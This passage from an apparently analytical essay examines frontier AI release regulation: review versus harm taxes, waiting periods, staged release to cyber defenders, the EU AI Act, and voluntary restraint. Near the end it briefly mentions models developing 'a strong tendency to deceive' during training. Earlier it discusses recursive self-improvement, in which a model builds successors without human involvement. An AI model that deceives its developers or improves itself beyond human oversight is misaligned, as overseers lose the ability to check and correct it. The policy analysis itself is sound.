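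Reviews can also make developers race to submit their models. If an agency examines one model at a time and takes 30 days for each, a developer that submits one day later than its rival releases 30 days later. The agency's staffing would then partly determine who released first.

### Why a tax on harm may fall short

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) compare review with taxes in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They consider the case where nobody knows how harmful a model is and the developer is more optimistic than the regulator.

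A tax equal to the harm a model causes leads the developer to make the best choices for society if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, but not if they disagree. Suppose 1,000 people would each pay 10 to use a model in each of two periods, and the model causes harm of either 0 or 40 per user. The regulator thinks these are equally likely, so it expects harm of 20 per user, more than the benefit of 10, and opposes a full release. The developer puts the chance of harm at 10 percent, so it expects to pay 4 per user in tax and keep 6, and releases the model to everyone.

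The regulator could instead set the tax in advance at its own estimate of 20 per user. That would stop the full release, but the developer would run too large a trial. Suppose a trial with 500 users is certain to reveal whether the model is harmful, and a smaller one with n users does so with probability √(n/500). Under the paper's formulas, if both periods count equally, the best trial has 125 users and a 50 percent chance of giving an answer. The developer would choose 405 users, because it is 90 percent sure that any answer will be favourable and let it sell to everyone.

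A higher tax could offset this optimism, but the regulator would have to know how optimistic the developer is. It cannot learn this by asking, because every developer would claim to be pessimistic in order to pay less tax.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a policy in two stages:

1. The regulator allows a full release if the expected harm is low enough. Otherwise it allows only a trial and limits the number of users, to 125 in the example.
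2. After the trial, the regulator uses the results to approve a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the model.

This policy works even if the regulator does not know the developer's beliefs, because the paper assumes that no developer is more pessimistic than the regulator. Every developer therefore wants at least as many users as the limit allows, so the limit determines the size of the trial.

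Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare using the regulator's own estimate of the danger, and the two-stage policy is best only by that measure. If the developer's optimism turns out to be justified, the policy will have been based on the regulator's mistake. The claim that the policy is best also rests on a comparison with taxes proportional to sales. A tax that confiscated a developer's revenue whenever the developer exceeded the right number of users would do as well, though it would effectively be a limit on users.

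An earlier version of the paper by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough alone, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. The 2026 version, which makes approval depend on trial results and gives developers and regulators different beliefs, reaches a different conclusion. The case for review over liability is therefore strongest where developers and regulators disagree most, or where a company could not pay for the damage.

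If a release cannot be reversed, a government can only allow or forbid it, because nobody can act on what a trial reveals. The developer of an open-weight model would have to run the trial on its own servers before publishing the weights.

The model has only one developer, so it does not show how the policy would affect a race. A limit on trial users would probably weaken the first-mover advantage, because a developer with 125 of 1,000 possible customers cannot take most of the market. Developers might then race to be approved first. If trial results are public and two developers have similar AI systems, each may also prefer to let the other run the trial.

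### Do waiting periods make developers submit earlier?

In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) claims that a mandatory wait before release makes AI less safe. The paper is a preprint that Qi labels preliminary, and it has not been peer reviewed. It considers two developers whose AI models become better and less harmful the longer they work on them. The first to release takes a given share of the market, and neither may improve its model during the wait. Qi argues that both would submit their models earlier to keep their original release dates, and so would release worse, more harmful models.

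Without a wait, a developer that releases at time t earns

e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × s,

where r is the rate at which it discounts later income, q is the model's quality, v is what customers pay for that quality and s is the developer's market share. In Qi's example, r is 0.1, α is 70 percent and quality rises from 0 towards 1. If one unit of time is a year, a developer is willing to go first after about 20 weeks. One that goes second would take about 2.4 years.

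With a wait of length Δ, a developer that submits at time a earns

e^(−r(a+Δ)) × v(q(a)) × s = e^(−rΔ) × [e^(−ra) × v(q(a)) × s].

The part in square brackets is what the developer would earn without a wait. The factor in front of it is the same for both developers and every submission date, so it doesn't change which date is best. Both developers should therefore submit exactly when they would have released without the rule. Qi's appendix divides out this factor and arrives at the original condition, but still subtracts the length of the wait from the submission date.

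| Rule | Submission | Release | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | Week 20 | Week 20 | 0.32 |
| Ten-week wait without improvements, as Qi claims | Week 10 | Week 20 | 0.17 |
| Ten-week wait without improvements, from Qi's payoffs | Week 20 | Week 30 | 0.32 |
| Ten-week wait with improvements allowed | Week 10 | Week 20 | 0.32 |

The last row suggests where the mistake came from. If developers may keep improving their models during the wait, their payoffs depend only on the release date, so they submit ten weeks early, keep working and release on the original day. Qi combines the submission date from this case with the model quality from the case where developers may not make improvements during the wait.

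With the submission date corrected, a ten-week wait raises welfare slightly, from −0.587 to about −0.576, rather than lowering it to −1.144 as Qi reports. Welfare rises because the model does more harm than good and the wait delays its release. Delaying a beneficial model would instead reduce its benefit to society.

The claim that both developers release in week 20 has a separate problem. Each would earn about 0.15 if they did, but either could earn 0.21 by letting the other release first and following later. In the standard solution of such games, one developer leads and the other follows. This does not affect the argument about the wait, because the common factor cancels whether they release together or in turn.

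Qi's claim could hold under an extra assumption that Qi mentions, that developers gain from being first to announce a model as well as from being first to sell it. A developer would then get publicity or a higher share price at submission, and the wait would delay only its sales. But the effect is small in Qi's example. If announcing first is worth 0.05, nearly a quarter of what the leader earns, a ten-week wait brings submission forward by less than a day, because the wait reduces the value of later sales by only 2 percent. The effect would be larger if models lost their value quickly.

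A waiting period would have a much larger effect on a developer that has to launch before a fixed date. If the wait is ten weeks and a rival not subject to the rule will launch in week 20, a developer that wants to launch first must submit by week 10, and it releases a worse model. Developers would also have a reason to submit early if the agency examined models one at a time. These are good reasons to worry about particular waiting periods, but they do not support the claim that every waiting period makes AI less safe.

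Qi's example also raises a difficulty for lawmakers. If developers may change a model during the wait, they can submit an unfinished one, and the wait achieves little. But banning all changes would prevent them from repairing flaws they find. A rule could allow safety repairs and ban training that increases capability, though inspectors would then have to distinguish the two.

### Voluntary review in the United States

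In May 2026 the White House prepared an executive order under which developers could share their models with the government for up to 90 days before release. Sharing would have been voluntary, with no penalties or licensing. According to Lee, David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, conveyed Silicon Valley's objections by phone on May 21, hours before the order was due to be signed, and the White House cancelled the signing. President Trump said the order would get in the way of America's lead over China. Twelve days later he signed Executive Order 14409, which limits the government's early access to 30 days.

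Because the review is voluntary, a developer that submits its model may lose up to 30 days to a rival that doesn't. It therefore has a commercial reason to take part only if it expects its rivals to do the same or fears that the government will otherwise do something worse. That fear may be reasonable, since the administration blocked the expansion of Anthropic's Project Glasswing in April, before there was any order.

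Two other releases that summer were interrupted or staged. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended in June and later returned, and OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a limited preview before its July release. Accounts of the dates differ, so it is hard to say how much time either company lost or whether rivals used the gap. Neither case is good evidence of how a 30-day review affects competition.

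Slightly more is known about what Anthropic lost by holding back the original Mythos model. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that the company kept the model back from February to June. He thought it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay was about four times as long as the longest review under the executive order. But Anthropic chose to delay the release, and Amodei has an interest in describing the loss as large.

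### Releasing to trusted partners first

During those months, Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing could use Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a comparable tool. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) reports that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before the public release.

Their paper models this kind of release as a game with three players. A developer decides when a defender and an attacker each get its new model. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, or work backwards from a patch the defender has shipped. In each round, the defender and the attacker each attempt one step, and their chances of success depend on which AI model they have.

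Suppose the old model gives either side a 20 percent chance of completing a step, and the new one gives 80 percent. Shipping a finished patch takes one more round.

| Who has the new model | Average rounds until the defender ships a patch | Average rounds until the attacker can exploit the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16 | 10 |
| Both | 4.75 | 2.5 |
| Defender only | 4.75 | 10 |

These probabilities are invented and leave out attacks based on the patch, but they show why the gap in capability between attacker and defender matters more than the level they share. The attacker still finishes first if both get the new model, but the patch usually comes first if only the defender has it.

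Landolt and colleagues find that releasing a model to the defender first is best for both the defender and the developer, whose payoff includes the defender's welfare minus the loss from delay. They compare this early access with security researchers' custom of giving a software company 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to fix a flaw before they publish it.

The strength of this result depends on the chances of success at each step, which Landolt and colleagues based partly on capability estimates from a panel of language models rather than on observed attacks alone. The panel used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own. Language models trained on much the same text may share mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. The early release remains the best choice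 across the panel's range of estimates, but the true values could lie outside that range.

The model also includes only one AI developer. If a rival releases an equally capable system three weeks into a planned 90-day period, attackers can use that one, and the defenders' advantage ends. The first developer then loses sales for little benefit. A partner that leaks access would have a similar effect. This form of release therefore works best for a developer with a clear lead, or under a rule that applies to all developers with comparable systems.

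Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as an example of the trials in their theoretical model, but it is an imperfect one. Their trials reveal how much harm an AI model does to the public. Security companies can show whether an AI model finds software flaws, but they are unlikely to reveal how criminals would use it.

Objections to gradual release date back at least to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages in 2019 to give policymakers and users time to prepare. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) notes that larger models came out before OpenAI had finished. It adds that a staged release delays useful applications and makes independent evaluation harder. Once he had access to GPT-2, a doctor at Imperial College London needed only 24 hours to adapt it to write scientific abstracts.

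### A wait before a model helps build its successor

All the rules so far concern when people outside the company get a model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposed a legal limit on how developers use new models internally. For an initial period of about 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), an agency could extend the period considerably, and safety work would have a narrow exemption.

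The proposal is a response to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better successor without human involvement, and the successor does the same. Amodei does not think today's models can do this, but he thinks models may be able to soon. The wait would give people time to study each model before it contributes to the next. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on models that advance the frontier. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it still uses a model for security and safety research during that period if it has confirmed that internal use is safe.

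Such a wait slows development more when the new model would speed up research more. Suppose the new model's successor would take 180 days of research with the old model, and the new model makes research s times as fast. If research continues at the old speed during a wait of w days, the wait delays the successor by w(1 − 1/s) days.

| Speed-up from the new model | Research time with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
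|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 120 days | 125 days | 140 days | 150 days |
| 3 times | 60 days | 69 days | 100 days | 120 days |
| 10 times | 18 days | 31 days | 72 days | 99 days |

A 90-day wait sets a developer back only a month if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, but nearly three months if it makes research ten times as fast. The rule therefore slows today's development only a little but would greatly slow the runaway improvement that Amodei fears. It also means that each generation of models must take at least 90 days, however good the models become.

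The proposed wait would not itself postpone public release, and it might bring some releases forward. A developer may keep a new model to itself because its researchers gain more from it than customers would pay. If the researchers cannot use it for 60 to 90 days, the developer has more reason to sell access during that time. If only models that advance the frontier had to wait, as in Anthropic's trial, a company that caught up could use its model at once and narrow the leader's advantage. Developers could also avoid the wait by making several small improvements instead of one large one, so that no single model counted as much more capable.

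Amodei's proposal also includes reviews that could lead regulators to block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. OpenAI's leaders replied the same day with a plan that would require a company to show it had guarded against the risks of each capability level before moving up to it. The delay would therefore have no fixed end. UA.News notes that OpenAI's leaders did not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

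Critics doubt that anyone could enforce the wait. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders cannot see when Anthropic's 14 days begin or what its researchers do during them, and that the company decides what counts as safety research. Amodei also wants the law to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would help them check the timing and the work. Defining safety research is harder, because some research advances both safety and capabilities.

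The required tests and risk reports have a similar weakness. The blogger thezvi observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the main developers already test their models before release and could write reports that satisfy the law without revealing much.

Other critics want a stricter law. Representative Greg Casar told his followers that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban it, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei rejects a ban or a pause because he thinks authoritarian states would continue and companies can build AI safely. A fixed wait is inadequate for a model that is too dangerous to use at all, because the developer may use it on day 91 even if nobody has found a way to control it. The agency's power to extend the wait is meant for that case, but if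 the agency can extend it without limit, the wait becomes a review that can end in refusal.

Some in the industry object for the opposite reason. Sacks had already accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that protect it from competitors. The proposal would apply only to frontier companies, which weakens the objection that it would burden small ones, but a company trying to overtake the leaders would become subject to it once it caught up. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News also cites, doubts the accusation because companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, and this debate is public.

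Congress has not enacted the waiting period. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and that their leaders want AI legislation. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, so the White House could still resist a bill.

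## Rules that cover only some developers, places or kinds of release

No law on frontier AI covers every developer, and most leave out some models or uses. Developers can respond by changing what they do so that a law doesn't apply. A partial rule also affects developers it doesn't cover, because they can better predict what their covered rivals will do.

### When only one developer must test

Suppose a law requires only one of the two developers in the running example to test before release, and that developer always complies. In the coordination version, the exempt rival also tests, because it gets 6 from testing and 5 from releasing without testing. In the dilemma version, the rival gets 7 from releasing without testing and only 6 from testing, so it doesn't test, and the regulated developer's payoff falls from 3 to 1.

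| Version | Free rival's best choice | Bound developer's payoff | Free rival's payoff | Chance that the free rival tests with errors (λ = 1), without and with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Test | 6 | 6 | 20% and 73% |
| Dilemma | Release | 1 | 7 | 13% and 27% |

People who warn that one country's rules give its rivals the lead assume something like the dilemma version. President Trump objected to the early draft of his executive order on similar grounds. People who think one country's rules can steady the whole industry assume the coordination version. The two groups disagree about how much a developer gains by releasing early when it is sure its rival will not. Each side is right about some models if the dilemma version fits most ordinary releases and the coordination version fits models that could ruin their own developers.

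In the coordination version, the rival that the law doesn't cover tests only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the covered developer will comply. A law that companies expect to break with little penalty may therefore not get either developer to test.

Whether a developer tests also depends on how many of its rivals the law leaves free. A developer with four free rivals will test only if it thinks each of them is at least about 90 percent likely to test. If the law binds two of the five developers, each free developer has two free rivals and the threshold falls to 82 percent. If it binds three, each has one free rival and the threshold is 67 percent. If it binds four, the last developer knows that everyone else will test. In the coordination version, extending a rule to the last few developers therefore helps more than applying it to the first few.

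### What each gap encourages

| What decides whether a rule applies | Example | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The EU AI Act covers models on the EU market | Launching elsewhere first, or skipping the EU |
| Date | Models on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply | Releasing before the deadline |
| Company size | Most duties in the three US state laws require revenue above $500 million | Staying small |
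| Training compute | 10^25 operations in the EU, 10^26 in the states | Staying just below the threshold |
| Openness | The EU spares some open-source models part of the documentation | Publishing weights |
| Use | The state laws' release reports do not cover internal use | Keeping a model inside the company |

The European law's rules on systemic risk apply to foreign developers that put a model on the European market as well as to European ones, as CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out. Suppose a fifth of each developer's payoff comes from the EU, both must test before they release there, and no rule applies elsewhere. In the dilemma version, both release tested models in the EU and untested ones elsewhere, and each gets 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.6, compared with 3 without the rule. Neither falls behind the other. But customers in the rest of the world still get an untested model, and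 Europeans get the tested one later.

Some Europeans use AI models before they are released in Europe. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI kept its video generator Sora out of Europe, guides spread online explaining how to reach it through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location.

Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* describes the AI Act's transitional provisions, which give older models the extra time. A developer with a nearly finished model in July 2025 could gain two years by launching it before the deadline. OpenAI released gpt-oss and GPT-5 a few days after the deadline, so it either could not release them sooner or did not think the two years were worth the effort.

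The revenue test probably has little effect on how companies grow. A company with $490 million in revenue is unlikely to turn customers away to avoid publishing a safety framework, and a large company cannot avoid the rules by using a subsidiary, because the laws count affiliates' revenue. The test matters more because it can exempt a capable newcomer while its larger rivals have to comply.

As computing power becomes cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more companies, including some far behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that legislators amended California's SB 1047 for this reason, to cover only models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million.

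### Models withheld or delayed in Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the research institute GovAI, covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 percent were released later in the EU than in the United States or never released in the EU. The equivalent figure for the UK was 7 percent. Meta had the highest rates, about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

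These percentages amount to 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of them mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as too little computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main barrier, especially its limits on training with personal data. Image, audio and video features had more problems than text features. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay.

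Well-known cases since 2024 fit this pattern. Some of them are features or video tools and not language models.

| Product | Lag behind the United States | Reason the company gave | Law most likely responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, web app | 71 days | None in detail | Unclear |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models, 2024 and 2025 | Withheld | "Unpredictable" regulation, in 2024 | Data protection |
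| Meta AI assistant | 18 months | Limits on training with Europeans' posts | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | About 5 months | Uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act | Competition |
| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode | About 1 month | None in detail | Unclear |
| Sora | Under 3 months | None in detail | Unclear |
| Google's AI Overviews | 9 months, then only eight countries | None in detail | Unclear |

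TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports the lags for Meta AI and AI Overviews. Despite the article's title, all these delays began before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. The Act could have contributed only if companies were already preparing for it.

Meta did not name a particular law in its explanation. AFP's *Meta will delay latest AI in EU over 'unpredictable' regulation* (2024) reported the explanation in July, a month after the Irish data protection regulator led Meta to pause its plans to train on Europeans' posts. More testing would not have solved that problem, because the dispute was about the models' training data, not their behavior. This may be why Meta withheld some models altogether instead of releasing them late.

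Only the web app for Claude 3 Opus reached Europe late. European developers could build on the model through Anthropic's programming interface on the same day as Americans, so Anthropic evidently didn't consider the model too dangerous for Europe. Opus was the highest-ranked model for some of those 71 days. GovAI found that the UK never had to wait for the top model.

Companies may also blame regulation for delays that have other causes. CEPA, a think tank, reports that many European policymakers think companies slow their launches to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) also asks whether the companies' motives were partly strategic. GovAI worked from public sources, so the causes it gives for delays depend partly on what companies chose to say. But a company that holds back a product loses sales, and regulators did intervene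 in some cases. For example, Google postponed its Bard chatbot in 2023 after the Irish regulator raised concerns.

Euronews (2025) puts the usual lag for major technology products at three to five months, but nearly nine in ten models in GovAI's count reached the EU without delay. Consumer products built on those models may take longer because they handle more personal data and must also comply with competition law.

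Delays have become rarer, and no public release in the first five months of 2026 came late to the EU or UK. GovAI suggests this is because companies have more experience with compliance and regulators have made the rules clearer. Its data can't rule out another explanation, because they show only whether European users waited longer than Americans. If a company held back its American launch until the European version was ready, the measured lag would be zero, even though European law had delayed the model for everyone.

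Disputes over personal data also provide little evidence about the effects of safety standards, because a company might react differently to a rule about dangerous capabilities. Comparing the EU with the UK is more useful because they have similar data protection laws. GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate of delays to stricter enforcement and slower guidance, so release decisions can depend on how a regulator applies a rule as well as on what the rule says.

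Meta's launch of its Muse agent shows how a regulator can supervise a product without blocking it. Meta first launched the agent in September 2026 and had brought it to the UK by late November. According to the *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, the ICO explained to Meta what its duties were before the UK launch, and Meta agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting. The statement does not mention whether these talks delayed the launch.

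### Since enforcement began

GovAI's data end in May 2026, before the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models that August, and no comparable count covers the months since. There is no well-documented case of a developer withholding a model from the EU because of the new powers, but MLex reports that GovAI's researchers expect enforcement could create barriers later. Markeviciute (2026) reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that one of the GovAI researchers, John Lidiard, wants policymakers to count delays as a downside when they design AI rules.

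American decisions have recently interrupted European access to AI models more than European law has. GovAI attributes Anthropic's withdrawal of its Fable and Mythos models to US export controls. It also lists several models that developers released in 2026 only to selected organisations, including Mythos and a cyber version of GPT-5.5. Amazon, Apple and Nvidia were among the partners with early access to Mythos. CEPS objects that smaller defenders gain nothing from this early access.

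The Commission's requests for information could still lead to further action. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, civil society groups asked EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed. They also want the EU to check developers' claims about their computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. The Commission is also seeking international rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, which suggests that it does not expect European law to steady the industry on its own.

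### Signing or refusing the European code

The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs can show compliance by following the code, while one that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance some other way.

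Meta refused to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code creates legal uncertainties and includes measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (TechRepublic, *Europe's New AI Rulebook*). Meta also thinks the code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025).

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. TechInformed reports that it accused the rest of the code of "overreach", and that no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still listed xAI as a partial signatory in September 2026, after enforcement began. It listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but not Meta.

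Meta refused the code, but the AI Act still binds it, so it is not a free rival like the one in the running example. The AI Office may question Meta more closely because it has no agreed method for judging the company's compliance. The refusal also doesn't explain Meta's high rate of delays, since most of them came before the code existed. xAI's choice is harder to interpret, but it apparently did not object to safety rules as such, because it accepted the chapter most relevant to catastrophic risk. It rejected the duties that would require it to explain more about its models and training data.

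### Whether rules spread to other places

A rule in one place can affect developers elsewhere if other regulators copy it. After the Irish regulator objected to Meta's plans, Brazil's data protection agency suspended a policy that let Meta train on Brazilians' data. *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (2024) reports that the agency had noticed that Meta applied different standards to European and Brazilian users, although their data protection laws are similar. The agency lifted the suspension after Meta made changes, and Meta AI launched in Brazil in October 2024.

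Companies do not necessarily extend one region's protections to users elsewhere. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers often write separate terms for different places. OpenAI has a European privacy policy, Anthropic's policy has a section for Brazil, and Meta has separate terms for its AI services in the UK.

A safety testing rule in one market may affect other markets more easily than a privacy rule does. A company can handle data differently in each country, but once it has tested a model for the EU, it also knows the results when it sells that model elsewhere. If the tests reveal a serious flaw, those other sales become harder to defend in court. This effect depends on the company finishing the tests before it launches anywhere, which a rule covering one market does not require.

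### How an exemption for open models works

The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation requirements, so a developer may be able to reduce its duties by publishing more of its model. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how such a rule changes the form of release.

In their model, a general developer chooses an openness level ω between 0 and 1. At 1, every component is public and anyone may use it freely, while a level just above 0 means that customers can reach the model only through the developer. The law sets a threshold θ. A developer that stays below it pays a penalty p, which can also stand for the cost of the duties that open models escape. A specialist then adapts the model and raises its performance from α₀ to α₁. The developer's payoff is

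[εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p,

where the last term applies only below the threshold. The developer's share of revenue from a closed model is δ, ε is the reputation it gains from an open one, and c is the cost of running the model for customers. The term α₀ω is the cost of documenting the model and managing the risks of opening it. Openness also makes adaptation cheaper, so the specialist improves the model by ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2.

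The table applies these formulas to a model with α₀ = 1, an equal split of revenue, ε = 0.15 and c = 0.01.

| Legal threshold θ | Penalty p | Developer's response | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Stays closed | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | Stays closed and pays | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | Opens to 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | Stays closed and pays | 0.19 | 0.50 |
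| 0.5 | 0.6 | Does not release | 0 | 0 |

A modest threshold with a large enough penalty makes the developer open its model and transfers some of the gains to the specialist. If the penalty is too small for the threshold, the developer pays it and changes nothing. If the threshold and penalty are both too high, the developer withdraws the model.

The main result is that a rule's effect depends on how good the model is before anyone adapts it. With a threshold of 0.2, the developer in the table opens its model if the penalty is above about 0.24. For a model five times as good, the penalty must be above 1.31, because the developer would give up more revenue by opening it. A fixed penalty loses its effect as models improve, so Qiu and colleagues suggest scaling penalties with performance or operating costs.

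For a weak model, a rule can benefit both companies. If α₀ is 0.1 and the model stays closed, the developer gets 0.049 and the specialist gets 0.050. If the developer instead opens the model to 0.5 and negotiates 80 percent of the closed revenue, the developer gets 0.067 and the specialist gets 0.104, because the specialist can improve the model much more. Without a rule, the developer would accept the 80 percent and then keep the model closed. That would leave the specialist with 0.02, so the specialist would not agree to the deal. A penalty of more than about 0.012 makes the developer's promise to open the model credible.

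Qiu and colleagues compare the model with real releases and find that developers keep more components closed when a model performs better, and that the best closed models have stayed several months ahead of the best open-weight ones. Google, for example, publishes weaker open models alongside its stronger closed ones. Meta has since done something similar with its Muse models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta published a small model distilled from a larger one but kept the flagship closed. DeepSeek's decision to publish R1 fits less well, unless DeepSeek valued reputation more than sales.

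This comparison supports the predictions for a market without a rule, but it does not test whether a threshold or penalty changes what developers publish. The model has only one general developer, so no developer in it opens an AI model to weaken a rival. It also counts more openness as a benefit but leaves out the harm that criminals could do with an open model.

The European exemption probably has little influence on frontier models. It does not cover models with systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, and Qiu and colleagues note that it also excludes models that earn money. When Meta released its Muse Wonder model in October 2026 without announcing whether it would publish the weights, Constantin wrote that this choice would determine Meta's duties under the Act. That can be true only if Muse Wonder is not a systemic-risk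 model, because otherwise Meta has the same duties whether or not it publishes the weights.

### Models used only inside the company

Current laws require developers to assess some risks of internal use, but none makes them wait before they use a model themselves. The three state laws require this assessment through the safety frameworks and, in California, the confidential summaries. The European duties apply mainly to models on the EU market, and the AI Act excludes research and development done before a model reaches that market. China's measures and the American executive order impose no duties on internal use. Amodei's proposed waiting period would be the first rule to delay internal use directly.

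The state laws count a partner's use of a model as deployment, so a developer that gives only a few companies access to find flaws in their own software would probably still have to publish a transparency report.

A release rule that binds only one developer can lead it to keep its model internal. Suppose that in the dilemma version a developer can also keep its model for its own research, which is worth 2. Without a rule, it releases the model, because releasing is worth 3 when the rival releases too. If the law requires only this developer to test, releasing after tests is worth 1, so it keeps the model internal. In the coordination version, the rival tests as well and the developer gets 6 from release, so it has no reason to keep the model internal. The example treats internal use and release as alternatives, but a real developer can use a model internally while testing it. This reduces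 what it loses by waiting, but a rule on release doesn't cover that early use.

Release may also be a late point to check for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that any dangerous properties, such as a strong tendency to deceive, will probably develop during training, when they are hardest to detect. A developer might therefore rely on a model with these properties for months before any duty tied to release applied.

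There is little public evidence that developers keep models from customers to use them in research. OpenAI's 2025 mathematics model and Anthropic's Mythos both stayed out of general release for months, but Anthropic cited the danger of cyberattacks, and OpenAI described its model as experimental. Research use is a plausible motive, since Ball and Ramakrishnan report that frontier developers are trying hard to automate much of AI research. Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait also implies that it would otherwise use new models sooner to develop their successors. But every company has a model before releasing it, so a delay alone does not show why the company waited.

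Researchers could separate these motives only if companies published when staff first used each model and what they used it for. California officials may learn part of this from the confidential summaries, but those cover catastrophic risks, not commercial reasons for holding a model back.

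## Voluntary restraint compared with binding rules

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed work on new models although no law required them to. If developers would show the same restraint without a rule, the rule adds little except paperwork. Its effect depends on whether developers believe one another's promises and whether keeping their own is in their interest.

### When a promise is enough

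In the coordination version of the running example, a developer's promise to test leads its rival to test too if the rival thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the promise will be kept. Once the rival tests, the developer has no reason to break its word. But the promise is hard to make believable, because a developer that secretly plans to release untested would make the same one. It also gains if its rival tests (a payoff of 5 instead of 3). Rivals learn more from a step that such a developer would want to avoid, such as a visible pause or an outside inspection.

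In a single play of the dilemma version, no belief is strong enough, because releasing is always the better choice.

Repeated interaction can change this, as it did in Abraham and colleagues' second model. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to the next release relative to this one, including the chance that there will be a next one. Suppose both developers test until one breaks the promise, and both release untested models from then on. Keeping the promise is then worth 6/(1 − δ), and breaking it is worth 7 + 3δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is better if δ is greater than one-quarter.

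That threshold is low, but it rises if rivals are slow to notice cheating. A developer that can cheat on k releases before being caught keeps its promise only if δ^k is at least one-quarter, so δ must be at least 0.5 for two releases and 0.71 for four. A developer that expects the next model to decide the whole race gives later releases almost no weight, so the threat of losing cooperation does not restrain it. Promises may therefore be least reliable when developers think they are close to AI that can build its own successors.

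### A race between capability and safety

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In its model, two firms each choose how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

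While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any moment, and the danger grows, or at least does not shrink, with the distance. Pausing above the threshold does not remove the danger, which lasts until safety catches up. Before any disaster, a firm with capability A facing a rival with capability B earns

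exp(αA − βB),

so its own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing pattern, tied firms race while they are below the threshold and develop only as fast as safety improves once they reach it. They pause to let safety catch up if they are somewhat above the threshold, but race if they are far above it. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader chooses the best moment to stop and wait.

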